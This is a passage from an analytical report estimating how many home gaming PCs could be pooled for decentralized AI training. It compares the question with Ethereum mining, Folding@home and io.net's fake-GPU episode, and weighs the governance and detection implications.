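A difficulty of 11,360 trillion gives 874 trillion hashes per second (874 TH/s). *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) reports the same rate for a week before mining ended.

Dividing the network's total hash rate by the hash rate of one card gives an estimate of the number of cards. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) equates 900 TH/s with 9.5 million RTX 3080s, or about 95 million hashes per second (MH/s) each. At that rate, 874 TH/s would take 9.2 million cards. The true number was higher because many miners had older or cheaper cards.

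*Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021) estimated Ethereum's electricity use from data on mining hardware. More than 500 benchmarks gave an efficiency of 0.48 MH/s per watt by September 2022, and the median card drew 109 watts, which implies about 52 MH/s per card. A sample of machines in one mining pool in late 2021 was less efficient, at 0.38 MH/s per watt.

| Assumed card | Hash rate per card | Cards needed for 874 TH/s |
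|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 120 MH/s | 7.3 million |
| RTX 3080 | 95 MH/s | 9.2 million |
| Typical card, from benchmarks | 52 MH/s | 16.7 million |
| Typical card, from the pool sample | 41 MH/s | 21.1 million |

Tom's Hardware also guessed that the actual mix of cards numbered closer to 20 million. All of these figures are slightly too high because some miners used ASICs, chips made for a single calculation, each of which could replace seven or more typical cards.

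### Mining rigs and gaming PCs

McDonald also found that, among about 70,000 machines a day in the same pool, the 31% running below 100 MH/s supplied only 3% of the hash rate. Those machines probably had one GPU each. Machines above 350 MH/s, typically with about six GPUs, supplied 74%.

If the whole network had the same distribution, machines with one GPU supplied about 26 TH/s, which would take about 500,000 cards at 52 MH/s each. That is 0.25% of the 200 million GeForce gamers used earlier as a base, compared with 0.14% for Folding@home at its peak. So payment may have brought in less than twice as many ordinary PCs as the pandemic did, even though the paid network as a whole was far larger than Folding@home.

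The estimate could easily be too low. Some miners gave many machines the same name, which made them look like one large machine, and a single pool may not be typical. Including every machine below 350 MH/s raises the figure to about 4 million cards, or 2% of the base, but many of the added machines were small rigs that hobbyists built for mining. These figures count machines that were mining at about the same time, so they already account for availability.

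Miners also bought a large share of their cards specifically for mining. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* divides an estimate of their spending by the average price of a desktop card, $1,056, and calculates that they bought 14.2 million cards between late 2020 and early 2022. That would mean they already owned only a few million of the cards they used.

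But the estimate of purchases is shaky. It averages 2.4 million cards a quarter, while Peddie, in *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, estimated that miners and speculators bought about 700,000 in the first quarter of 2021. Peddie inferred this from the number of cards sold beyond what new PCs normally need, so the method doesn't count gamers who mined in their spare time. If the lower figure is more accurate, miners already owned more of the cards they used than the higher one implies.

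### What miners earned

Estimates of Ethereum miners' revenue in 2021, their best year, range from $16.5 billion in *Bitcoin Miners' Revenue Rose 206% in 2021* to $23.4 billion in ForkLog's *Bitcoin miners earned $16.7 billion in 2021*. A rule change that August probably explains much of the gap. After the change, miners received only the tip portion of each transaction fee. The higher estimate seems to count the whole fee, so the lower one is the better guide to miners' income.

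The hash rate was 643 TH/s in May 2021. If that was close to the year's average, a card doing 52 MH/s would have earned about $1,300 of the year's $16.5 billion, or 15 cents an hour. At $0.15 per kWh, its electricity cost less than 2 cents an hour. An RTX 3090 would have earned about 35 cents an hour, the same as the hypothetical payment for an RTX 4090 in the budget for 100,000 GPUs.

At those rates, a typical card bought for $1,056 would have paid for itself in about 11 months. An organizer who pays enough to attract reluctant gamers might therefore also attract people who buy cards to earn the payment. That would enlarge the pool, but with small commercial sites instead of existing home PCs.

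Income then fell while the network kept growing. The Block's *Ethereum miners reach $1.29 billion in revenues in March* (2022) reports that miners' monthly revenue peaked at $2.4 billion in May 2021. That is about 26 cents an hour for a typical card. By September 2022, revenue had fallen to roughly $20 million a day, or 5 cents an hour per card, yet the hash rate was 36% higher than in May 2021. Miners had already paid for their cards, so they had a reason to continue as long as the income covered the electricity.

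### Why training is a harder job to share

Mining suits scattered machines almost perfectly. Miners can find a valid number only by trying one after another, and checking a number takes little computation, according to the documentation of Expanse, a smaller coin with the same algorithm. The GPUs don't need one another's results. Each miner receives a short description of the puzzle and occasionally sends back an answer, so even a very slow internet connection is enough.

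A miner could also switch off at any moment without making anyone else lose work, and could resume guessing soon after switching back on. A node in Agora, however, has to repeat its warm-up after even a short absence.

Many mining cards would not have qualified for the open training runs either. Node0 required an Nvidia card with 16 GB of memory. In November 2021, 45% of the GPUs running the mining software HiveOS were not made by Nvidia, according to HiveOS statistics that McDonald cites. Two models with 8 GB, the RTX 3070 and the RX 580, made up about a quarter of the total.

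No organizer directed these machines to a joint task, either. Each miner decided whether to compete for the reward built into the software. The number of new coins hardly depended on how many GPUs were mining, so each additional card reduced the income of the others. By contrast, an organizer who pays by the hour pays more in total for every card that joins.

Miners' money came mostly from people who bought the coins. New coins accounted for about 94% of miners' revenue in March 2022, and transaction fees made up most of the rest. A training organizer could copy this by issuing a coin, but would have to persuade investors to buy billions of dollars' worth every year to support a pool of the same size.

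Cryptocurrency mining shows that millions of people and companies will run GPUs for an anonymous network when the pay is good and the software is simple, but not that they would accept the demands of a training run or that the same number of machines could work on one model.

### When the payments stopped

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that does not need mining, in a change called the Merge. The coins that GPUs could still mine were worth little by comparison. The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge* (2022) reported that the leading coins paid miners just over $1 million a day in total.

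Mining income fell sharply within hours of the Merge. An RTX 3090 had grossed about $2.80 a day through NiceHash, a popular mining service, but made about $0.65 when Tom's Hardware tested it just afterward. That was less than the PC's electricity, which cost $0.96 a day at $0.10 per kWh. Mining a coin directly could bring in up to $1.35. Five months later, Kiffer and colleagues found that income per unit of computation was still 87.7% below its level before the Merge.

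They also measured how much of Ethereum's computing power moved to other coins. Because each coin uses a different calculation, they compared how fast 12 common cards ran each one, then used the conversion that gave the smallest increase, so the first and last rows of this table are minimums. The middle row comes from *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (2022), on DSHR's Blog, and may use a different method.

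| Time after the Merge | Share of Ethereum's former computing power still mining |
|---|---|
| First day | at least 41% |
| One month | about 23% |
| Five and a half months | at least 12% |

The final level was close to a forecast from the week before. Harper and Vera (2022), in *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb*, calculated that other coins could take in about 16% of Ethereum's hash rate before the average miner, paying $0.06 per kWh, stopped making money. Far more than that arrived on the first day, and many miners left once they saw what they were earning. In forum posts that Kiffer and colleagues read, some miners said they stayed at a loss because they hoped the coins would rise in price, wanted the heat or believed in mining.

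A training organizer should expect a similar reaction to a sudden pay cut. The run might lose few nodes as long as payments still cover the owners' electricity bills, but if payments fall below that level, most of the pool could disappear in a day. Paying in coins makes this harder to control, since the organizer can't set their market price.

Nobody tracked where all the cards went. Many miners sold theirs, often before the Merge. *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market* (Harper, 2022) reports that prices of the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 fell by about 60% in the year to August 2022. The end of a chip shortage probably contributed to the fall. Cards that gamers bought second-hand became part of the installed base of gaming PCs. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, moved GPUs to AI and other computing, and some owners listed theirs on rental marketplaces.

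If 17 million cards were mining before the Merge and 12% continued, about 15 million stopped. Vast.ai advertises just over 20,000 GPUs today, many of which never mined Ethereum. The marketplaces stayed far smaller than the mining network, despite the surplus of cards and owners who were used to being paid for them. Lack of demand is a likely reason, because few customers in 2022 had AI work that suited scattered 8 GB cards.

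### Paying for machines that don't exist

Several newer networks offer coins to people who supply GPUs for AI. They often advertise how many GPUs have registered, but that number can be misleading, as it was in April 2024 at io.net, a company that rents out other people's GPUs. io.net had led suppliers to expect a share of its forthcoming coin.

Its reported total had reached more than half a million, according to Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop*. After critics questioned the figures, Ahmad Shadid, then chief executive, published an explanation. Tests had first reduced the total to 120,000 "verified" machines, but people had found ways to cheat the tests too. The final count was about 12,000 real, active GPUs that could work in clusters, or 2.4% of the half million.

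Shadid blamed people who faked GPUs to collect rewards. Some used virtual GPUs sold by others, and some exploited leaked user IDs to make false machines appear on the company's public display. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports that about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect in one spike.

The 12,000 is also the company's own figure. It may leave out some honest suppliers, since Shadid said that supply could be temporarily lower while partners reconnected. It doesn't measure how many of the GPUs were in homes, either.

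Rewarding people for each machine they register encourages this kind of fraud because inventing another machine takes almost no effort. Ethereum was largely immune because it paid for valid answers, which a fake GPU can't produce. Training work takes more computation to check, and duplicating every task, as SETI@home did, would halve the network's output.

Io.net instead tests the machines. Its documentation, *Proof of Work*, describes an hourly puzzle that normally keeps a device busy for up to 15 minutes, and a check that the device has as much memory as the supplier claims. At 15 minutes, the puzzle takes a quarter of the machine's time, and an RTX 4090 computer drawing 600 W would use about 54 cents of electricity a day on it at $0.15 per kWh. The test can also fail if the owner is using the GPU for something else, which is a serious problem for a gaming PC. Passing proves that the GPU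 exists and is fast, but not that it will do a customer's work correctly.

A deposit can make cheating more expensive. Suppose a false machine earns R dollars a month unless the network detects it, which happens with probability p, and detection costs the cheat the reward and a deposit of S dollars. Cheating loses money on average if

S > R × (1 − p) / p

With a reward of $30 a month, a deposit of about $3 is enough if the network catches 90% of false machines, but the deposit has to exceed $270 if it catches only 10%. Honest owners also have to pay the larger deposits that weak tests require.

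According to *IO Staking*, io.net asks for at least 200 of its coins per card and holds them for 14 days after a supplier decides to withdraw them. It can take part of the deposit if the supplier fakes a machine or provides inadequate service. Gamers who might switch off their PC at any time would have to buy coins before earning anything, then risk losing some of them.

### Why Bitcoin is a poor comparison

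Bitcoin's mining network is larger in money terms than Ethereum's ever was, and Epoch AI uses Bitcoin's roughly $30 billion of equipment as one guide to how far decentralized training could grow. That figure may fairly indicate how much investors will spend on a network that rewards computing, but it provides little information about home PCs, because almost none of the equipment is in them.

People could mine Bitcoin on ordinary processors and graphics cards in its early years. Then manufacturers developed ASICs, chips that can only mine and so can't train an AI model. Coin Metrics describes industrial miners running tens of thousands of them, and these miners chose sites with cheap electricity. Ethereum's designers tried to prevent this concentration in large operations by choosing a calculation that gave ASICs little advantage, but machines with several graphics cards still did most of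 the mining.

Something similar could happen in a paid AI pool, where the specialised competitor is the data-centre GPU. In io.net's example deposit calculations, an H100 has an earnings multiplier of 10 and an RTX 4070 has a multiplier of 0.25. *Proposed Device Block Reward Multiplier* reports that io.net added more than 800 H200s, a newer data-centre model, in June 2025. Together they have about the same rated computing power as 4,800 RTX 4090s, and io.net did not need to recruit any gamers to get it.

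## How large a share one organizer could marshal at once

The number of machines that one organizer could have online at the same moment is

M = B × q × j × a

where B is the installed base, q the qualifying fraction, j the joining rate among owners of qualifying machines, and a the availability. Suppose the installed base is 100 million GPUs, one per computer. If 5% qualify, that leaves 5 million. If 1% of their owners join, the organizer has 50,000 machines, and if those are available 62% of the time, about 31,000 are online on average. That is 0.03% of the installed base.

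The pool's useful computing power is

P = M × p × u × e

where p is the rated power of one machine, u the useful fraction and e the relative efficiency. P is the rated power of a data centre that would train at the same speed.

A data centre doesn't reach its full rated speed either. The Pluralis-8B run turned about 22% of its pool's rated power into training operations. Its relative efficiency was 0.63, so the comparable data centre managed about 35%. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a pool therefore performs

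C = 0.35 × P × 8.64 million

training operations. If each of the 31,000 machines is rated at 80 TFLOP/s, u is 0.7 and e is 0.63, the total is about 3.3 × 10^24. That happens to be the figure Rahman gives for DeepSeek v3.

### Three cases

The three cases below use Nvidia's count of 100 million RTX computers as the installed base. The true number is probably higher, which would raise the number of machines in each case but not the shares. Each case also assumes 80 TFLOP/s per machine, about half the rating of an RTX 4090, because most cards with 16 GB of memory are mid-range models.

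| | Unpaid appeal | Market-rate payment | State-backed effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying fraction, q | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| Joining rate, j | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Availability, a | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Machines enrolled | 2,000 | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| **Machines online at once** | **800** | **12,000** | **300,000** |
| **Share of installed base** | **0.0008%** | **0.012%** | **0.3%** |
| Useful fraction, u | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
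| Relative efficiency, e | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Training operations in 100 days | 5 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| The same, after the loss from many copies | 2 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^24 |

The last row is included because the efficiency of 0.63 comes from a run with only about 15 copies of each middle stage, and each operation contributes less to training as the number of copies grows. Extrapolating from small experiments, Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 nodes, each holding a copy of the model, would need six times as much computation as a single cluster. By the same rule, the market-rate case would need 4.3 times as much, since its 12,000 machines, divided into seven stages, would hold about 1,700 copies of each stage.

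This is probably too pessimistic for a large model. Rahman assumes that the loss shrinks as models grow. A larger model would also need more stages, so the same machines would hold fewer copies of each. With 100 stages, the 12,000 machines would hold 120 copies and the loss would be about 2.5-fold, although every text would have to cross 99 home connections in each direction. The last two rows are best read as the ends of a range.

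The unpaid case uses the central values for a run with Node0's entry rules. Its 800 machines would do at most 1.7 times as much computation as Pluralis-8B and would take two and a half times as many days. An organizer relying on donated gaming PCs could therefore roughly repeat what Pluralis has already done.

Nobody has measured what share of owners would join at market rates, so the figure here is a guess. When Ethereum mining ended, perhaps 0.25% of gaming PCs were mining at once, which means about 0.4% were enrolled if availability was 0.6. Salad, which rents out ordinary gaming PCs, lists more than 60,000 daily active GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware, or 0.06% of 100 million. But Salad pays little, and the owner of a 16 GB card can earn more than most, so 0.5% seems fair for an organizer who pays well.

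At 20 cents per connected hour, these 12,000 machines would cost $5.8 million over 100 days. About 430 H100s could do the same work for $2.9 million at the October rental price of $2.74 an hour, even before counting the loss from many copies.

The state-backed case is deliberately generous. It assumes new software that accepts almost any computer with a 16 GB card and lets a node join within ten minutes. It also assumes that one owner in 20 enrols, which is more than the highest estimate for mining implies. The organizer would have to reach owners worldwide, but a government could expect cooperation mainly at home and in friendly countries. With access to a third of the installed base, the organizer would have 100,000 machines online.

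The state-backed total is slightly above the 3.8 × 10^25 operations of Llama 3.1 405B, but counting the loss from many copies reduces it to less than twice the total for DeepSeek v3. Both figures are below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53, and only the higher one exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25.

These counts are averages over the day. If an unpaid pool of gaming PCs had the same geographic spread as SETI@home's computers, it would fall to about three-quarters of its average at the daily low, so a run that needed a fixed number of machines would have to plan for 600 instead of 800.

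### Which input moves the result most

Changing one input of the market-rate case at a time shows how much each matters. The training totals leave out the loss from many copies, except in the last row, where the low value of e includes it.

| Input | Range | Machines online | Training operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying fraction, q | 1–11% | 3,000–33,000 | 3 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^24 |
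| Joining rate, j | 0.05–3% | 1,200–72,000 | 1 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^24 |
| Availability, a | 0.4–0.8 | 8,000–16,000 | 9 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^24 |
| Useful fraction, u | 0.25–0.97 | 12,000 | 5 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^24 |
| Relative efficiency, e | 0.15–0.63 | 12,000 | 3 × 10^23 to 1 × 10^24 |

The joining rate matters most because its highest plausible value is 60 times its lowest, while for availability the highest is only twice the lowest. A good experiment on what share of owners join for 20 or 40 cents an hour would therefore improve the estimate more than any further study of how long people leave their computers on.

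The range for q assumes Node0's entry rules. Under Pluralis-8B's rules, q is about 0.09%, and the same recruiting effort would put only 270 machines online. So the organizer's choice of software can matter almost as much as its offer to owners. Software that is hard to install or blocks games also lowers the joining rate.

Setting q, j and a all to their lowest values gives 200 machines, and setting them all to their highest gives 264,000. The three values are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the combined range is about 800 to 96,000 machines. For the unpaid case, the same method gives 90 to 6,500.

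### Counting a limit twice

The formula works only if each input leaves out the limits that the others cover, but many published figures combine several limits. For example, the estimate of 500,000 ordinary PCs mining Ethereum already counts only machines online at once, so multiplying it by an availability of 0.4 would wrongly reduce it to 200,000.

The joining rate and the qualifying fraction, q, can overlap in the same way. Requests to join Pluralis-8B came from 612 internet addresses, which belonged mostly to people who had read the entry rules. Dividing 612 by all gaming PCs and then multiplying by q would count the hardware requirements twice, so the joining rate should be 612 divided by the number of qualifying machines.

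The relative efficiency figure of 0.63 has a smaller problem. It already reflects Pluralis's spare nodes, so also subtracting 10% of the pool for spares would count some of the same loss twice.

The joining rate covers only active hosts, so an estimate that starts from a project's registered total needs an extra term for the owners who have left.

### The largest pools so far

The pools in this table accepted older and weaker cards than a training run could use, so each share is a fraction of the larger base of 200 million GeForce gamers.

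| Pool | GPUs | Share of 200 million | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated: Folding@home, 2020 | 280,000 | 0.14% | Active within three days |
| Rented: Salad, 2026 | over 60,000 | 0.03% | Active on a given day |
| Mined: Ethereum, 2022, all GPUs | 17–21 million | about 10% | Mining at once, mostly in purpose-built rigs |
| Mined: Ethereum, 2022, PCs with one card | about 500,000 | 0.25% | Mining at once |
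| AI training: Node0, 2025 | 303 to 1,700 | under 0.001% | Took part at some point |
| AI training: Pluralis-8B, 2026 | about 61 | 0.00003% | Contributor nodes online at once, under a cap |

The market-rate case has fewer machines than Salad, but all of them must meet the entry rules. If only 4% of Salad's GPUs met those rules, Salad would have 2,400 suitable GPUs. The true share is probably higher because people with good cards have more reason to rent them out. Even so, the organizer would need more suitable gaming PCs than Salad, the best-known service for renting them, seems to have.

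The state-backed case would need slightly more GPUs online at every moment than Folding@home had active over three days. Folding@home reached its count at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic and had no memory requirement. Ethereum mining shows that enough money can bring this many GPUs online, if the work is simple and owners can stop whenever they like.

AI training has pooled far fewer computers than the other uses. The unpaid case would have about 13 times as many nodes as Pluralis-8B, and the market-rate case about 200 times as many. Nobody has tested training software with thousands of home computers, so the estimates for the larger cases also assume that the software would work at that scale.

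### The size of the unused pool

Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis describe an "enormous pool of compute" that is currently unusable for training. The pool includes GPUs owned by universities and independent researchers as well as gaming PCs, but "enormous" is reasonable even for the gaming PCs alone. If the average RTX card is rated at 30 TFLOP/s, which is a rough guess, 100 million of them have the rated computing power of about 3 million H100s. That is about a fifth of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in AI data-centre chips at the end of 2025.

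The share that meets Node0's rules is much smaller. Four million PCs at 80 TFLOP/s each have the rated computing power of about 320,000 H100s, close to Epoch AI's figure of 300,000 for Anthropic's New Carlisle site, one of the largest data centres at the time. So if every owner of a qualifying machine joined and never switched it off, the organizer would have roughly the computing power of one very large data centre, before any losses from dropout or slow connections.

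Long (2024), the founder of Pluralis, makes the stronger claim in *Decentralized Training Looms* that such networks could assemble several orders of magnitude more computing power than any centralized developer. He accepts that donated computers won't be enough, since Folding@home's peak was about a hundredth of the computing power of the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. His evidence is that people build far larger networks when they are paid. Bitcoin miners used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times as much power as Meta's H100s would use.

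However, Bitcoin's machines can't train a model, which a comparison in watts doesn't show. Ethereum is a better test because its miners used GPUs. If 17 million cards were rated at a generous 30 TFLOP/s each, the network had the rated computing power of about 500,000 H100s, more than the New Carlisle site. Long is therefore right that an organizer can use payments to assemble a pool of GPUs on the scale of the largest data centres. But Ethereum's miners earned $16.5 billion in 2021, enough to rent almost 690,000 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour, if so many were available.

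### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up after five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubts that decentralized runs can keep growing this fast for that long, because organizers would have to find as much computing power as frontier training uses. It doesn't expect them to catch up this decade.

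Epoch AI makes three comparisons to judge how much room for growth is left. Folding@home's peak rate, sustained for 100 days, would give about 2 × 10^25 operations. Bitcoin's equipment cost about $30 billion, enough to build an AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations. The third comparison is the stock of data-centre chips, some of which may be idle at any time. From the first two, Epoch AI concludes that the largest networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, enough to sustain the current growth for three to six years.

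Only Folding@home's figure covers home computers, and it is too high for this purpose because most of the project's GPUs could not have joined a run with Node0's rules. If the same surge happened today and 4% of the 280,000 GPUs qualified, about 11,000 could join and perform at most about 10^24 operations in 100 days, a twentieth of the total Epoch AI derives.

The growth figures don't fit together well either. Epoch AI writes that there is room for runs with 50 to 5,000 times as much computation. At 20-fold growth a year, that room would run out in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Three to six years would fit growth of about fourfold a year, the rate at which decentralized runs were gaining on the frontier. The lower limit of 30 also depends on the starting network. Templar, the largest that Epoch AI found, already ran at 9 × 10^17 operations a second, so Folding@home's peak was less than three times as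 high.

These problems make the forecast more cautious about growth, which supports its conclusion that decentralized runs won't catch up soon. Past growth also came mainly from adding data-centre GPUs. Covenant-72B, which ran on Templar, used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations according to Rahman, 16 times as many as Pluralis-8B. Its model was too large to fit on any gaming card. A network of small companies with data-centre chips might keep growing quickly for years, but that growth wouldn't be evidence that gamers would join.

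### Why home computers might be unable to supply a frontier-scale run

The case against a frontier-scale run on consumer machines has five premises. Here "frontier-scale" means at least 10^26 operations.

1. Few consumer machines qualify.
2. Few owners of qualifying machines would join.
3. Many of the machines that join would be absent at any moment.
4. The machines that are present would train less efficiently than a data centre.
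5. A data centre would do the same work for less money, so anyone able to pay would use one.

Few consumer computers qualify with current software, but software can change. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* argues that networks of smaller actors could train capable models if developers can divide training into parts that suit consumer hardware. Memory is not a fixed barrier, since one layer of Llama 3 70B takes up only about 2 GB at 16 bits per weight, as Long notes, and several machines can share a layer.

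But machines that don't qualify now are also less useful. If new software raised q from 4% to 50%, and the average qualifying card were then rated at 30 TFLOP/s instead of 80, the available computing power would rise about fivefold, not twelvefold. Upload speeds are also a problem. Node0 probably needed about 80 Mbit/s in each direction, while the average upload speeds in April 2026 were 57 Mbit/s in the United States and 47 in China, according to figures that Rahman cites.

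**Few would join.** The record of every unpaid pool supports this premise, but mining shows that it holds less well when people are paid. The strongest counterexample would be a company that already has software on people's computers and turns sharing on by default. If it did this on 100 million PCs, 10% qualified, half of their owners left it on and availability was 0.4, two million machines would be online at once. With fast warm-up, they could perform 3 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, or about 3 × 10^25 after the loss from many copies. This is the only route considered here that could reach frontier scale.

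No company has announced such a plan. Microsoft's patent filing describes rewards for owners, and IBTimes UK reports that Microsoft could act as a middleman between them and outside AI developers, but that the company has not set out a payment scheme. TechRadar's *'That'll definitely bring in the year of the Linux desktop'* says in its headline that most Windows 11 users already hate the idea. Complaints about a patent filing are a poor guide to what people would accept for money, but they suggest that many owners would try to turn the feature off.

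**Many machines are absent at any given time.** This is the easiest problem to overcome, because the organizer can recruit more machines and pay only for the hours they are connected. The time nodes lose warming up is a bigger problem, but better software could remove most of it.

Experts disagree about how serious the loss of efficiency is. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher, told Transformer that a frontier run on ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. The largest example of low-communication training mentioned at that time had 10 billion parameters. Epoch AI later concluded in a review that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, because developers had not yet combined many of the available ways to reduce traffic.

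Covenant-72B has since strengthened the second view. Rahman reports that its nodes spent 94.5% of their time computing and that it matched Llama 2 70B with substantially less training text. He estimates that a run of 10^25 operations over 100 Mbit/s connections would cost about three times as much as in one place. But he assumes sites with 16 powerful chips each, so a few dozen sites are enough. A run on home computers would need thousands of copies of the model or very long pipelines, and no experiment comes close to either. A three- to tenfold loss is a reason to expect a smaller or slower run, though an organizer with enough machines could make up for it.

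Long has two replies to the objection that data centres are cheaper. Home computers avoid some costs, such as cooling, which he puts at about 40% of a data centre's operating expenses. More importantly, he thinks price matters less than the quality of the best model a network can train, because users move to the best model and their payments spread its training cost over many uses.

The reply about quality works only if the network can outgrow the data centres, and the three cases suggest that it can't. Even the state-backed pool would train at about 5 × 10^18 operations a second, before accounting for the loss from many copies. Epoch AI puts the largest data centres at 3 × 10^20 at the end of 2025, almost 60 times as much. The premise is weaker for organizers who can't buy or rent data-centre chips, because a cheaper option doesn't help them if they can't use it.

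The argument depends mostly on the second and fifth premises. Better software could weaken the first, third and fourth, but it can't make owners join or make a gaming card cheaper to run than an H100 for the same work. The argument doesn't settle the case of a platform that enrols its users by default. Any other organizer would fall short by a factor of at least two on generous assumptions, and about 75 at market rates, before counting the loss from many copies.

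### What governance researchers expect

Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to keep leading, because those companies can adopt any method that makes decentralized training more efficient and apply it to far more chips. If they are right, better training software would let a pool of home computers do more without closing its gap to the frontier. It could still spread capabilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier, which Kryś and colleagues consider a governance problem in itself. They also see possible benefits, including models that no single company controls.

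Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that fears about decentralized training are overstated, because only about a dozen companies own data centres that could support a frontier training run, even one split across several sites. Their argument doesn't count home computers, but the estimates here suggest that adding gaming PCs would rarely change the conclusion, since even 300,000 of them would do the work of fewer than 15,000 H100s.

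Transformer adds that reinforcement learning might make monitoring harder, because it needs less communication. Home computers are better suited to reinforcement learning than to pretraining. A gaming PC doesn't need to hold the whole model to help generate answers, because software can split the model among several machines. Prime Intellect did this in SYNTHETIC-2, a project that generated training data, according to Epoch AI. Far Labs, a start-up that wants to rent out idle PCs, has designed its service to do the same on home hardware. But Tom's Hardware reports that Far Labs is aiming at smaller open models, so it is unclear how well splitting would work for a frontier model.

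*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also reports a more sceptical view from Mueller, who argues that AI computing power is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control over distributed infrastructure. This objection would be strong if there were enough computing power outside data centres to train frontier models. Home PCs probably don't provide enough, so a regulator that ignored them would miss little frontier training. The objection is stronger for purchased chips at many small sites.

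### Could recruitment on this scale stay unnoticed?

Electricity use would not reveal the individual hosts. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied sites with 16 H100s. Such a site draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. Sacramento's utility has flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. A gaming PC that draws 600 watts for 60% of the time would raise an average household's draw from 1.2 kilowatts to about 1.6 kilowatts.

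Hidden training is much more likely to be discovered through the people who know about it. Parshall calculates that a run of 10^26 operations at sites of that size would need about 130 hosts, and notes that each host adds to the number of people who know. The market-rate case would need 20,000 owners to do about a hundredth as much training. Rahman lists whistleblower programmes among the most effective countermeasures to hidden training and considers internet traffic a poor signal.

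If each of the 20,000 owners has a one in 10,000 chance of telling a journalist or an official about the project, the probability that nobody does is only 14%. With the 500,000 owners of the state-backed case, it is effectively zero. An investigator could also find participants without a tip. In the market-rate case, one in 200 owners of qualifying PCs would be taking part, so a random survey of 600 such owners would have a 95% chance of including at least one participant.

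An organizer also has to reach owners to recruit them. Folding@home grew through news coverage and Nvidia's call for gamers to join, and rental services advertise openly. Regular payments to owners leave records at banks or payment companies and may appear on tax returns.

An organizer could hide a pool's purpose more easily than its existence. The new rental services that Tom's Hardware describes isolate customers' jobs from the rest of the owner's computer and encrypt their communication, so owners may not know what they are helping to compute. But the service's operator knows who its customers are, and would find a large order hard to miss. An order for 12,000 GPUs would be a fifth of Salad's daily total. Heim and Pilz likewise point out that cloud companies know who rents large amounts of computing power from them. Governments could learn of such orders by requiring rental services for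 home computers to report them.

A cryptocurrency network might have no central company to ask. It would still have to publicise its coin, because computer owners will accept it as payment only if they expect other people to buy it.
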